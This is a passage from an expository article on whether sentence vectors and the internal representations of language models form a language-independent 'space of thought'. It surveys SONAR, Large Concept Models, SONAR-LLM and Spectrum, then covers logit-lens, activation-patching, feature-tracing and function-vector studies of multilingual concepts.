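Janeiro and colleagues also tested OmniSONAR with one vector for a text longer than a sentence. It performed well on paragraphs of about three sentences, with an error of 2.2 percent when the candidates included altered paragraphs. They then used transcripts of talks, along with altered versions that lacked a sentence, contained one from another talk, or had their sentences in a different order. The error averaged 7.7 percent and ranged from 1.2 percent for German to 17.3 percent for Korean.

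The researchers think that encoders trained on sentences rely too much on the beginning of a long text. A smaller version that they trained on aligned paragraphs cut the average error to 2.3 percent and the Korean error to 4.1 percent. With suitable training, then, a single vector can hold enough detail to distinguish a talk from a version with one sentence missing, though writing out the talk from the vector would require much more. Another approach, used in Meta's model Spectrum, is to give each sentence its own vector and process the series with another network.

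The encoder also matches individual words across languages. In a comparison of 14 language pairs, its internal vectors for words corresponded most closely in the seventh of its sixteen layers and less closely at the top, where the network prepares the sentence vector. Further training on word matching improved the top layer slightly, but the near-miss error for whole sentences rose from 2.7 to 3.0 percent in a test on 57 languages.

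## Models that compute on sentence vectors

Testing whether sentence vectors reveal a space of thought requires a system that computes a new sentence's vector from the vectors of other sentences. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta (2024) built such a system on top of SONAR and called it the Large Concept Model, because it treats each sentence as one concept. They wrote in *Large Concept Models* that they wanted to model "the underlying reasoning process, not its instantiation in a particular language".

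### Predicting the next sentence

A program cuts a text into sentences, and the SONAR encoder turns each one into a vector. A transformer reads the vectors so far and predicts the vector of the next sentence, and the SONAR decoder turns that vector into text. Training changes only the transformer. It receives no words and no information about which language the text is in.

An ordinary language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one. No program can list all possible sentences, so the simplest version of the Large Concept Model uses regression instead. It predicts a single vector, and training reduces the squared distance between that vector and the vector of the actual next sentence.

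Suppose Anna opens a letter, and the next sentence is equally likely to be "She laughed" or "She cried". For simplicity, let their vectors be the points 1 and −1 on a line. A model that predicts 1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. A model that predicts 0 always has an error of 1. In general, if x is the actual next vector, μ the average of all the possible ones and c the prediction,

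average of |x − c|² = |μ − c|² + average of |x − μ|²

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the best prediction is always μ. But there may be no sentence at μ, or only one that has nothing to do with Anna. A model that works word by word doesn't have this problem, because it can give "laughed" and "cried" a probability of 0.5 each and then pick one.

Image generators face the same difficulty, since many different pictures fit one description, and Meta's team borrowed their solution, diffusion. In training, a program mixes the actual next vector x with random noise ε:

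noisy vector = α x + σ ε

The network learns to recover x from the noisy vector and the preceding sentences. To write a new sentence, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in 40 steps. Training still uses squared error, so each guess is an average, but only over sentences that fit the current noisy vector. In Anna's case, the best guess from a noisy value z is tanh(αz/σ²). With pure noise, α is 0 and so is the guess. When α² and σ² are both 0.5, a value of z = 0.5 gives a guess of 0.61. When α² is 0.9 and σ² is 0.1, the same z gives more than 0.999, which is almost exactly the value for "She laughed". The random noise therefore determines which of the two sentences the network writes.

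A third approach, quantisation, approximates the sentence vector by choosing one vector from each of 64 lists of 8,192 and adding them together. The first choice gives a rough approximation, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. Each choice takes 13 bits, for a total of 832, which should be ample for a sentence. Yet text decoded from these approximations reached only about 70 percent of the BLEU score that the original vectors gave. The researchers had fitted the lists to keep the approximations close to the original vectors, but a vector close to the original can still decode into different words.

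The table compares the variants, which have about 1.6 billion weights each, to an ordinary language model with 1.4 billion weights trained on the same data. The first three columns cover predictions of the next sentence in short stories. "Link to context" is how much more probable the preceding text makes the predicted sentence, as measured with the language model GPT-2. The last two columns cover whole stories written on request. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference story, and coherence is scored from 0 to 1.

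| Model | Distance to the actual vector | Distance after decoding and re-encoding | Link to context | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.177 | 0.237 | 0.06 | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| Diffusion, one network | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.98 | 33.4 | 0.97 |
| Diffusion, separate network for context | 0.233 | 0.231 | 1.14 | 33.6 | 0.94 |
| Quantised, trained to predict the vector | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.61 | 30.9 | 0.85 |
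| Quantised, trained to pick list entries | 0.240 | 0.246 | 0.68 | 28.0 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary language model | – | – | – | 34.9 | 0.98 |

Regression predicted vectors closest to the actual ones, as it was trained to do, but this advantage disappeared when the decoder turned its predictions into text. The resulting sentences had almost no connection with the story. On web pages, the preceding text even made the sentences slightly less probable. Barrault and colleagues think the predicted vectors were averages that matched no relevant sentence.

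Diffusion largely solved this problem, but the ordinary language model still scored higher on both measures of whole stories. *Distillation of Meta’s Large Concept Models Paper*, an online commentary, points out this gap and the lack of standard tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Story-writing and summarising give only indirect evidence about reasoning, because a text can be coherent without containing any inference a reader could check.

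### Summaries in English and forty other languages

Meta then trained a diffusion version with 7 billion weights on 142 billion sentences and compared it with language models of similar size. These are the results for short summaries of news articles. The last three columns are scores from automatic classifiers, where 1 is best.

| Summaries by | ROUGE-L | Fluency | Supported by the article | Covers the main ideas |
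|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model | 23.7 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 20.4 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 21.2 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| People | 100 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The Large Concept Model's summaries shared the most wording with the human ones but did worst on the other measures. Barrault and colleagues suspect that the classifiers favour text written by language models, and the human summaries' low score for support makes this plausible. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the human summaries beat the Large Concept Model's on fluency and main ideas.

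The model's shortest summaries of documents of about 5,000 words scored 26.9 on ROUGE-L, against 37.7 for Llama's, although the classifier rated the model's as better supported by the source. When the model expanded news summaries into articles, its fluency score fell to 0.47, against 0.84 for Llama. The researchers also had a concept model predict a vector for each paragraph's plan before writing the paragraph. This raised a coherence rating only from 2.74 to 2.82 out of 5.

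The results in other languages are more impressive. The model had trained only on vectors of English sentences, but it could summarise news in 41 other languages because SONAR could encode and decode them. It scored 30.4 in Vietnamese and above 20 in Burmese, Hausa and Welsh. Across six languages that Llama officially supports, it averaged 20.2 and Llama averaged 19.7. But the six include English, where the Large Concept Model scored 23.5 and Llama 20.7. The reported figures imply that both models averaged about 19.5 over the other five.

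A tie is still strong evidence for the shared-code claim, since Llama had been trained on those languages. The vectors of a Burmese article had to be close enough to English ones for the model to process them, and the decoder had to write Burmese from a vector computed by a network trained only on English sentences. The tie is weaker evidence for the thought claim, because a model can produce much of a news summary by selecting and shortening what the article says. The model did copy less of the articles' wording than Llama did, but SONAR's decoder tends to paraphrase anyway.

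### What a small error does to a sentence

A computed vector is never exactly right, so the decoder has to cope with vectors that are slightly off. To find out how well it does, Barrault and colleagues took 50 million pieces of text, added noise to their vectors and decoded the results. For a noise level α between 0.1 and 0.9, the altered vector was

√(1 − α) × x + √α × ε

They called a text fragile if the decoded version differed greatly from the original. As noise increased, BLEU fell faster than a similarity score from an independent encoder, so the wording changed before the topic was lost. Long texts were more fragile than short ones. The most fragile five percent typically contained web links, references, identification codes, numbers or a mixture of languages. Replacing a name or number with a similar one introduces an error, whereas "big" can often replace "large".

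Even the mildest noise in this test, at α = 0.1, shrinks each entry of the vector by 5 percent and adds random noise with a standard deviation 0.32 times the range spanned by the middle half of the entry's usual values. How fragile the vectors are also depends on the decoder. After the researchers trained it further on noisy vectors, it tolerated noise better and also restored undisturbed sentences more accurately, with BLEU rising from 79.5 to 88.0 on one test set.

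A more general obstacle remains even when the decoder is trained. SONAR learned to put sentences with nearly the same meaning close together, but nothing in its training determined how far apart loosely related sentences should be. Consecutive sentences in a text are usually only loosely related. For example, "She cried" could follow "She opened the letter" in a story, but the two are not paraphrases, and a space arranged for translation won't necessarily make it easy to compute one sentence's vector from the other's.

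### Training through the decoder

In *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) kept the SONAR vectors but changed how the model learns to predict them. They used the training formula from the 2014 translators, log P(actual next sentence | v), but their model predicts the vector v from the preceding sentences, and the decoder's weights stay fixed.

The formula no longer rewards the model for finding the average position. After Anna opens her letter, the best v makes the decoder give "She laughed" and "She cried" a probability of one half each. If such a vector exists, it represents a choice between two sentences. The program makes that choice in the decoder, when it picks the word after "She", so the concept model no longer has to determine what happens next.

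The method worked much better than either of Meta's variants in the comparison. Dragunov and colleagues trained all the models on simple children's stories and had GPT-4o grade the models' continuations, apparently out of 10. These are the grades for the largest versions.

| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Plot | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
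| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Large Concept Model, diffusion | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Large Concept Model, regression | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

In one of SONAR-LLM's stories, Lily puts a cake in the oven, waits for it to bake and then "took it out of the house". The sentence is well formed but says "house" where it should say "oven". One might expect this kind of error from a vector near the correct one, though small language models make such slips too. The ordinary model also wrote better summaries of longer news articles, with a ROUGE-L score of 19.3 against SONAR-LLM's 15.5.

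SONAR-LLM was particularly weak with exact numbers. It succeeded 21.6 percent of the time when it had to find a number in a long text and repeat it. Training the decoder as well raised this to 41 percent.

The main practical attraction is speed, since a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. Dragunov and colleagues calculated that SONAR-LLM needs less computation than an ordinary model once a text exceeds about 4,000 tokens. But they assumed an average of 60 tokens per sentence, while Barrault and colleagues assumed 10 to 20. With shorter sentences, the saving would be smaller.

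### Restating a step and finding the next one

In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of sentence vector on logic puzzles and arithmetic, which have a single right answer, unlike stories and summaries. They adapted GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to reason by producing one vector per step instead of writing the step out.

To train restating vectors, they had an encoder read a single step of a solution and a decoder reproduce it from the vector. To train predictive vectors, they had the encoder read the question and all the steps so far, and the decoder write the next step. In a sum about apples, a restating vector might stand for "Tom has 3 + 4 = 7 apples", while a predictive vector computed from the same point would stand for the step after that.

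The decoder reproduced between 98.5 and 100 percent of unseen sentences word for word from the restating vectors. The table shows how many problems the models solved when they took each predicted vector directly back as input, without decoding it into text.

| How the model reached its answer | Logic | Common sense | School maths | Rearranging blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, without steps | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |
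| Steps written in words | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Steps as restating vectors | 86.0 | 27.5 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Steps as predictive vectors | 92.6 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 70.5 |

These results are the clearest case in which the content claim holds but the thought claim does poorly. In the blocks task, a model using vectors that preserve every word did worse than one that took no reasoning steps. In maths, these vectors helped, but less than half as much as written steps. Predictive vectors did better than word-preserving ones on all four tasks and beat written steps on two. A vector useful for reasoning may have to represent what follows from a sentence, which translation doesn't require an encoder to include.

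The researchers also tried decoding each predicted vector into a sentence and encoding that sentence again before the next step. With restating vectors, this raised the maths score from 29.6 to 38.9. Re-encoding replaces a slightly wrong vector with the vector of an actual sentence, so errors are less likely to build up. In maths, part of the benefit of writing a step down seems to come from restricting the step to one exact statement.

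The predictive vectors are the best evidence here that a network can reason in a vector space, and using them took about half as much computation, on average, as writing out the steps. But the models were small, and Hwang and colleagues trained them separately on each kind of problem. The models could also read the question in words at every step, so they weren't reasoning from sentence vectors alone. Because the vectors didn't come from a multilingual encoder, their success doesn't show whether such reasoning would be independent of language.

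### Spectrum

Spectrum, which Janeiro and colleagues built on OmniSONAR, takes in a passage as sentence vectors and answers questions about it in words. A six-layer network processes the passage's sentence vectors together, so that information from each can affect the others. Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion weights, receives the question in English words, uses attention to draw information from the processed vectors, and produces the answer in English.

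Before adding Llama to the training, the team trained the six-layer network to predict the next sentence's vector. Contrastive training at this stage led to better later results than training with squared distance. To check that the vectors retain enough detail, the team also trained a version of the system to copy documents. It reproduced English texts averaging 6,725 characters almost exactly from their sentence vectors, with a BLEU score of 99.7.

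Spectrum itself trained only on English text. Its main test was XBelebele, a set of multiple-choice questions in English about passages in 122 language varieties. Spectrum answered 61.9 percent correctly, compared with 53.0 percent for the unmodified Llama with 3 billion weights and 63.1 percent for a Llama with 8 billion. Spectrum adds 6.5 billion weights to the smaller Llama, so the comparison between those two isn't quite even, though Janeiro and colleagues calculate that they need about the same computation.

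Spectrum's lead was larger at identifying the topic of a sentence in some 200 languages, where it scored 80.0 percent against 66.1 for the larger Llama. But Spectrum had trained on the English part of that test. In a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, it beat the smaller Llama by nearly ten points in languages with little text, but did somewhat worse than Llama in English. Replacing English words with vectors evidently lowers accuracy, though better coverage of other languages can outweigh the loss.

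Spectrum could also answer questions about recordings, although it had never trained on speech. On a spoken version of XBelebele covering 91 languages, it got 62.7 percent right, compared with 63.6 percent when given the same passages as text.

This transfer, like the OmniSONAR decoder's success with new languages, is stronger evidence for the shared-code claim than a low retrieval error, because training fitted Spectrum's weights to the positions of English vectors and the weights still worked on vectors from Hausa text or speech. Any traces of the language or the speaker's voice left in the vectors must be small enough, or separate enough from the content, to cause few errors. But the questions and answers were always in English, so the test covers only transfer from other languages into English.

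It is harder to tell how much of the reasoning happens in the vectors. For example, a passage might state that a museum closes on Mondays, and the question might be when a visitor could go. The vector supplies the fact about Mondays, while Llama handles the question and the possible answers and has most of the machinery for connecting them to that fact. Llama could do the same with an English translation of the passage. The six-layer network may contribute by relating sentences to one another, but the scores don't separate its contribution from Llama's. A useful test, which Spectrum's published baselines don't include, would be to translate each passage into English from the same vectors and give Llama the text. If Llama did equally well, the vectors would be serving as a very good translation.

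### Concepts learned inside language models

More recent systems still predict units larger than a word but no longer use a ready-made sentence space. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) describes ConceptLM, which learns its own list of concepts and predicts them in addition to the next token. ConceptLM did better than standard token-level models on language modelling and other tasks, and the method also worked when used to further train an existing model with 8 billion weights.

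In *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), a concept summarises a group of neighbouring tokens. The report warns that plain regression would let the model produce arbitrary vectors, so the prediction has to be a mixture of entries from learned lists. The training still uses squared error, and a probability-weighted mixture is itself an average, so the lists restrict where such averages can lie but don't prevent them.

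These results favour using concepts to aid a word-by-word model, whereas the Large Concept Model was meant as an alternative to one. The training objectives do not require the new concepts to be the same in every language or to correspond to a sentence a person could read.

Other researchers have models reason with their own internal states, without first defining any concepts. According to a survey, *The Latent Space* (2026), a central motive is that written reasoning is often redundant and that language forces it into a sequence of separate words. One method, Coconut, feeds a model's last internal state back in as its next input. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison, it solved 97.0 percent of the logic problems, more than any version with sentence vectors, but only 37.9 percent of the block problems, barely more than the model that answered directly. Hwang and colleagues link success on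 the logic problems to keeping several possibilities open at once. When they trained each predictive vector to resemble the vector of a single sentence, the score on the logic problems fell from 92.6 to 81.6 percent, while the score on the block problems rose from 70.5 to 80.8 percent.

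## Shared concepts inside large language models

SONAR and OmniSONAR produce similar vectors for a sentence and its translations because their designers trained them to. An ordinary large language model learns to predict the next token in text that happens to be in many languages. It has no bottleneck, and no term in its training objective compares an English sentence with its Turkish translation. If researchers find that such a model still uses one code for several languages, they have discovered something about how it works that its designers did not train for.

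Researchers have looked for a language-independent code mostly with single words. They first read a model's internal vectors, and later also replaced them while the model was running. Many now describe multilingual processing in three stages: the early layers convert the input language into shared concepts, the middle layers work with those concepts, and the last layers convert the result into words of the output language.

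### One vector per token, updated at every layer

A language model starts with a learned vector for each token of the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, processes it, and adds the result to the vector that was already there:

h_i(j) = h_i(j − 1) + f_j(h_1(j − 1), …, h_i(j − 1))

Here h_i(j) is the vector at token i after layer j, and f_j is the computation in that layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, it has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. A text of 20 tokens therefore has 20 vectors at every layer, and none of them has to represent the whole text.

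After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector h at the final token with an output vector u for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token is w) = exp(u_w · h) / Σ_k exp(u_k · h)

Since h has the same length at every layer, a researcher can also apply this formula at a middle layer, as if the model ended there. This technique, called the logit lens, lists the words that the intermediate vector most resembles.

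### Reading the middle layers as words

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on three sizes of Llama 2. English made up 89.7 percent of the models' training text and Chinese only 0.13 percent, though that was still 2.6 billion tokens. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives *fleur* ("flower") without one. The model correctly answers 花, but in its middle layers the logit lens shows the English word "flower", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

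The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly. When the models translated into Chinese or filled a gap in a Chinese definition, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English counterpart had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it, and jumped in the last five layers. When the models only had to repeat a Chinese word, the two probabilities rose together, but when they repeated German, French or Russian words, the English word still came first.

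The logit lens reveals almost nothing about the early layers. Its predictions there had an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of an even choice among 32,000 tokens. The early vectors may still contain plenty of information, but in a form that doesn't match the output vectors.

Wendler and colleagues favor the explanation that Llama's middle layers work in a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages. Another possibility is that Llama translates French into English and then English into Chinese. The logit lens would look much the same either way, because it can display a concept only as a word in some language. Suppose a vector has two numbers, the first representing the idea of a flower and the second the language, with positive values for English. The output vector for "flower" is (1, 1) and the one for 花 is (1, −1). If the middle layer contains (3,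 0.5), the two words score 3.5 and 2.5. With no other strong candidates, "flower" gets 73 percent of the probability and 花 gets 27, although the vector is mostly about flowers and only slightly about English.

Like a probe, it also leaves open what the later layers do with the vector.

### Putting a book where a lemon was

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a vector. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves a vector, then runs it on a target prompt, replacing the corresponding vector with the saved one. If the answer changes, the later layers must have used some difference between the two vectors.

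Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied this to word translation in Llama 2. In one example, the source prompt lists five German words with their Italian translations, followed by the German word for "book". The target prompt lists five French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word for "lemon". Without intervention, the model would answer *libro* ("book" in Italian) to the source prompt and 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) to the target prompt.

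Suppose the experimenters patch at layer 14. They run the source prompt and save the vector at its last token, just before the missing answer. They run the target prompt through layer 14, replace the vector at its last token with the saved one, and continue with layer 15. The vectors at all the other tokens, including those for the French word for "lemon", stay unchanged. Then they record the probabilities of "book" and "lemon", each in Italian and in Chinese. The experimenters repeated this at every layer, with 200 pairs of prompts.

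| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | What the patch has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬, "lemon" in Chinese | nothing |
| 12–16 | *limone*, "lemon" in Italian | the language |
| 17–31 | *libro*, "book" in Italian | the language and the concept |

The answer *limone* is informative because it isn't the correct answer to either prompt. By layer 12, the last token's vector already specifies Italian as the output language but doesn't yet contain the word to translate. The remaining layers then use attention to get that word from the target prompt, where it is still "lemon". In this task, the output language therefore reaches the last token before the concept does, though Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work that found the reverse order when models recall facts.

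This result doesn't yet establish a shared concept. The model might represent "lemon" as a specifically French word and use separate machinery to convert French into Italian and French into Chinese, much as the direct systems of early machine translation did. A shared concept would instead serve as an interlingua.

### A concept averaged over five languages

To decide between these possibilities, Dumas and colleagues patched the vector at the word to be translated, "lemon", with the vector for "book" from a German prompt. They did this at every layer from a chosen one upward, so that later layers could not restore "lemon" there. The model then answered with the Chinese word for "book", provided that the patch began no later than about layer 15. After that, information about "lemon" has already reached the last token.

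They then patched in an average. The source prompts contained the German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words for "book", and asked for translations into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

average of the vectors = concept part + average of the language parts

and the concept survives. If concept and language can't be separated, the average is a jumble of five different codes, and the model should have trouble translating it. In fact the probability of the right Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not have this effect, so the gain came from mixing languages and not simply from averaging out noise. The same improvement appeared in other models, including Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, Mistral 7B and Aya 23, which its makers trained specifically to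 be multilingual.

The averaged vectors also worked in a longer task. When Dumas and colleagues inserted one into a prompt for a dictionary definition, Llama's definition was about as close in meaning to the real ones as when the prompt contained the word itself, or closer.

These experiments show that the languages share enough for the model to translate from the shared part, but not that this part makes up most of the vector. Suppose three languages encode "book" as (2, 3, 0, 0), (2, 0, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 3). Any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.31, but the average of all three is (2, 1, 1, 1), in which the first entry, the shared one, is the largest. Averaging shrinks whatever differs between languages, so it can make a partly shared representation work as if it were fully shared.

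The choice of languages was also flawed, because one of the five averaged vectors came from the Chinese word for "book", and Chinese was the language of the answer. The patch from German alone shows that the Chinese vector isn't necessary, but it may account for some of the improvement.

### Shared concepts during training

A later experiment avoids most of this problem. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) averaged only over languages other than English and the target prompt's input and output languages, although Cantonese remained when the answer was in Mandarin, a closely related language. They studied EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, at 26 points during its training on 4 trillion tokens. English made up half of the text for most of that time, while Estonian and Finnish made up about 1 percent each.

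Körner and colleagues used 256 pairs of nouns and accepted an answer only if the whole word was right. Earlier experiments had checked only the first token, which can't distinguish "organ" from "organizer" if both start with the same token. For most pairs of languages, the model translated an averaged concept at least about as accurately as the actual word, and this was already true early in training. They found little sign of a stage in which the model learned each language separately before merging them.

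The shared concepts worked better for some languages and words than for others. Patching helped most when the answer was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian. The patched model often mistranslated rare words, and with French or Spanish input it did worse on the rarest ones than the unpatched model. Most mistakes were near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt".

Native speakers who examined the answers found that some of the apparent improvements had little to do with better translation. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM translated the word as "avocado", but when given the averaged concept it wrote "attorney", the answer in the test's dictionary. In most other languages, the word for lawyer doesn't also mean avocado, so averaging removes that sense. The model also tended to copy French *tour* unchanged into English, where it has a different meaning, but wrote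 "tower" from the averaged concept. In both cases, the patch made the problem easier by removing the misleading French word. A similar effect may partly explain the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found, although they accepted a wider range of synonyms.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a longer series of steps. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, answers when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a second network to approximate the model's internal computations using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to something recognisable, such as size or the start of a quotation in French. The researchers then traced which features led to the answer.

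The model processed the three prompts in much the same way. Features for smallness and for oppositeness led to features for largeness, while other features responded to the prompt's language and led to a word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three, so the prompts shared fewer of the important steps than the count of 20 suggests.

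Lindsey and colleagues checked the diagrams by changing features in the model itself. When they replaced the features for oppositeness with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model answered French and Chinese prompts with a synonym of "small" in the same language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

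These swaps bear on the argument between Fodor and Hinton because they test whether the network uses the parts of a thought. Researchers can replace the operation ("opposite of") and the thing it applies to ("small") separately, and later steps respond correctly to each change. The parts are patterns of activity, as Hinton would expect, but they combine somewhat as Fodor said the parts of a thought must. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses Fodor's phrase, describing the shared features as a sign of "a kind of universal 'language of thought'".

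In an experiment that used only English and no sentence vectors, Lindsey and colleagues came closer to testing the claim about thought. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Changing an unstated intermediate step therefore changed the answer to match.

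These results call for caution in generalising, because the tracing method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases are successes. To turn opposites into synonyms, the researchers had to set the new features to six times their normal strength, a state the model would not reach by itself. The change began to work at about four times normal strength in all three languages, which suggests a common mechanism. The features for oppositeness seem to act on those for largeness by redirecting attention, which the method doesn't explain, so the researchers can identify what comes before and after this crucial step but not how it works.

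To see whether shared features are common, the team compared paragraphs on many subjects with their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 100 features are active for the English paragraph, 80 for the French and 60 for both, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers and little at either end, as the three-stage account predicts. According to Anthropic, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the increase was especially large between Chinese and the two European languages. However, Claude also wrote the translations, so if it translates more literally than people do, the overlap with human translations would be lower.

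### Does the shared space lean towards English?

Researchers disagree about how language-neutral these concepts are. *How do large language models handle multilingualism* takes the strongest position, that the middle layers use English for reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues report that Schut, Gal and Farquhar also argued in 2025 that models privilege English representations. Wendler and colleagues hold an intermediate view, that the concepts are not English words but lie closer to them than to words in other languages.

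Lindsey and colleagues take a similar view of Claude 3.5 Haiku and describe its lean toward English in more detail. The multilingual features for largeness connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their counterparts in other languages. To answer in French, the model relies more on additional features specific to French words. It relies less on such features in English, because the features for an English quotation mainly switch off other features that would have suppressed the English word. English is thus the model's default output, even though the features that compute the answer are active in all three languages.

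"Thinking in English" could mean that the middle layers contain codes for English words, or only that their concepts are easiest to turn into English. Körner and colleagues made a comparison that helps separate these meanings. They patched in the average that excluded English and, separately, vectors from a prompt in which the model copied an English word. If the concepts were codes for English words, the English vectors should have worked best everywhere. They did best at first when the answer was in English, but for answers in Chinese and Russian they did no better than the average, and sometimes worse. However, ordinary translation from English into Chinese and Russian remained more accurate than translation from any patched concept, so English kept some advantage.

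The amount of English in the training data probably matters. EuroLLM's training data had a much smaller proportion of English than Llama 2's. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tests this by retraining models on different mixtures of English and other languages. It reports that multilingual models use shared representations and consistent internal circuits for equivalent questions, and that the mixture of languages shapes those representations.

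For *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German, used them to calculate concept vectors in three other models, and read these vectors with the logit lens. The stories were the same for all three models, but the writing systems of the top words differed. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the top words for the cooperation vector included Korean *hamkke* ("together") and Japanese *o-tagai* ("mutually"), though none of the stories was in either language. The language that the lens displays therefore depends on the model as well as the concept, so the English words in Llama's middle layers, which started the dispute, are weak evidence for how language models in general work.

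A shared space also doesn't guarantee that a model can answer the same questions in every language. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues note that a model can answer a question in English that requires several facts, but fail on the same question in another language. They ask whether the facts are missing or inaccessible. If knowledge is stored in shared concepts, the failure must occur in the steps that lead into or out of them. Otherwise, some of the knowledge is tied to English.

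### How separately language and concept can vary

In the simplest version of the three-stage account, language and concept lie in directions at right angles, so an experimenter could change one without changing the other. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, examined this for all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models. For English and French, for example, they took the difference between the output vectors of each English word and its French translation, then averaged these differences to get a direction.

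Ordinary angles can mislead here, because output vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Marinov and colleagues therefore used an adjusted product:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

Σ is a table of how much each entry of the output vectors varies and how much each pair of entries varies together. Suppose the first entry has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. For a = (2, 1) and b = (2, −1), the ordinary product is 4 − 1 = 3, which suggests that the directions are related. The adjusted product divides each term by its entry's variance, giving 4/4 − 1/1 = 0.

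By this measure, most directions that had no language in common were nearly at right angles to each other. That alone means little, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually are. The exceptions are more informative because they reflected relationships between the languages. Some also reflected spelling, such as the overlap between directions involving German and one for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns.

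Adding a language direction to the model's vectors raised the scores of words in that language, as intended, but gave little control over the text the model then wrote. However, the directions came from output vectors, and according to the three-stage account, language and concept should be easiest to separate in the middle layers. The languages were also all European and written in the Latin alphabet.

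Interventions on selected features have worked better. Lindsey and colleagues changed the output language through features in the first few layers that detect the language, and the study with retrained models did so through a small set of language features in the final layers. These results suggest that a model detects the required language in its early layers and applies it in its late layers. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* studies failures in which a model switches language in the middle of an answer. It identifies small groups of neurons that help track the intended language, and describes this process as interacting with another that represents meaning.

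### A vector for "translate"

Translation requires an operation as well as a concept and a language. Researchers use the term "function vector" for a vector that represents a task. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) asked whether a function vector for translating English into one language would also help translate it into others.

They extracted the vectors from three small models with 2 to 3 billion weights. Take English to French. They gave a model lists of English words with their French translations, and other lists in which they had shuffled the translations. Then they took each attention head's average output on the correct lists and inserted it into runs on the shuffled ones. Heads that did most to restore the right answer went into the vector, which is the sum of their average outputs. To use it, the researchers added it to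 the residual stream at one layer while the model processed an English word without any examples:

new h = h + α |h| × v / |v|

where v is the function vector and α sets the strength. With 120 English words and ten target languages, vectors from English to French, German or Spanish all moved the correct translations up the model's list of likely next tokens, even in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For "password", Llama 3.2 became more likely to write Spanish *contraseña* by 21 percentage points, and Chinese 密码 and Czech *heslo* by less than one point each.

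The heads support the same conclusion because, depending on the model, six to eight of the ten most important heads for each translation direction were the same in all directions. When the researchers removed the function vector's direction from the residual stream, translation got worse in several languages, while scores on other tests changed by at most one or two points. This shows that the model normally depends on the vector, whereas the patching experiments showed only that inserting a vector can produce an effect.

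The vector evidently represents something like "translate", without fully specifying the language. But a word's rank can improve a great deal, for example from 10,000th to 5,000th place, without the model writing that word as a translation.

### Recognising a concept and steering with it

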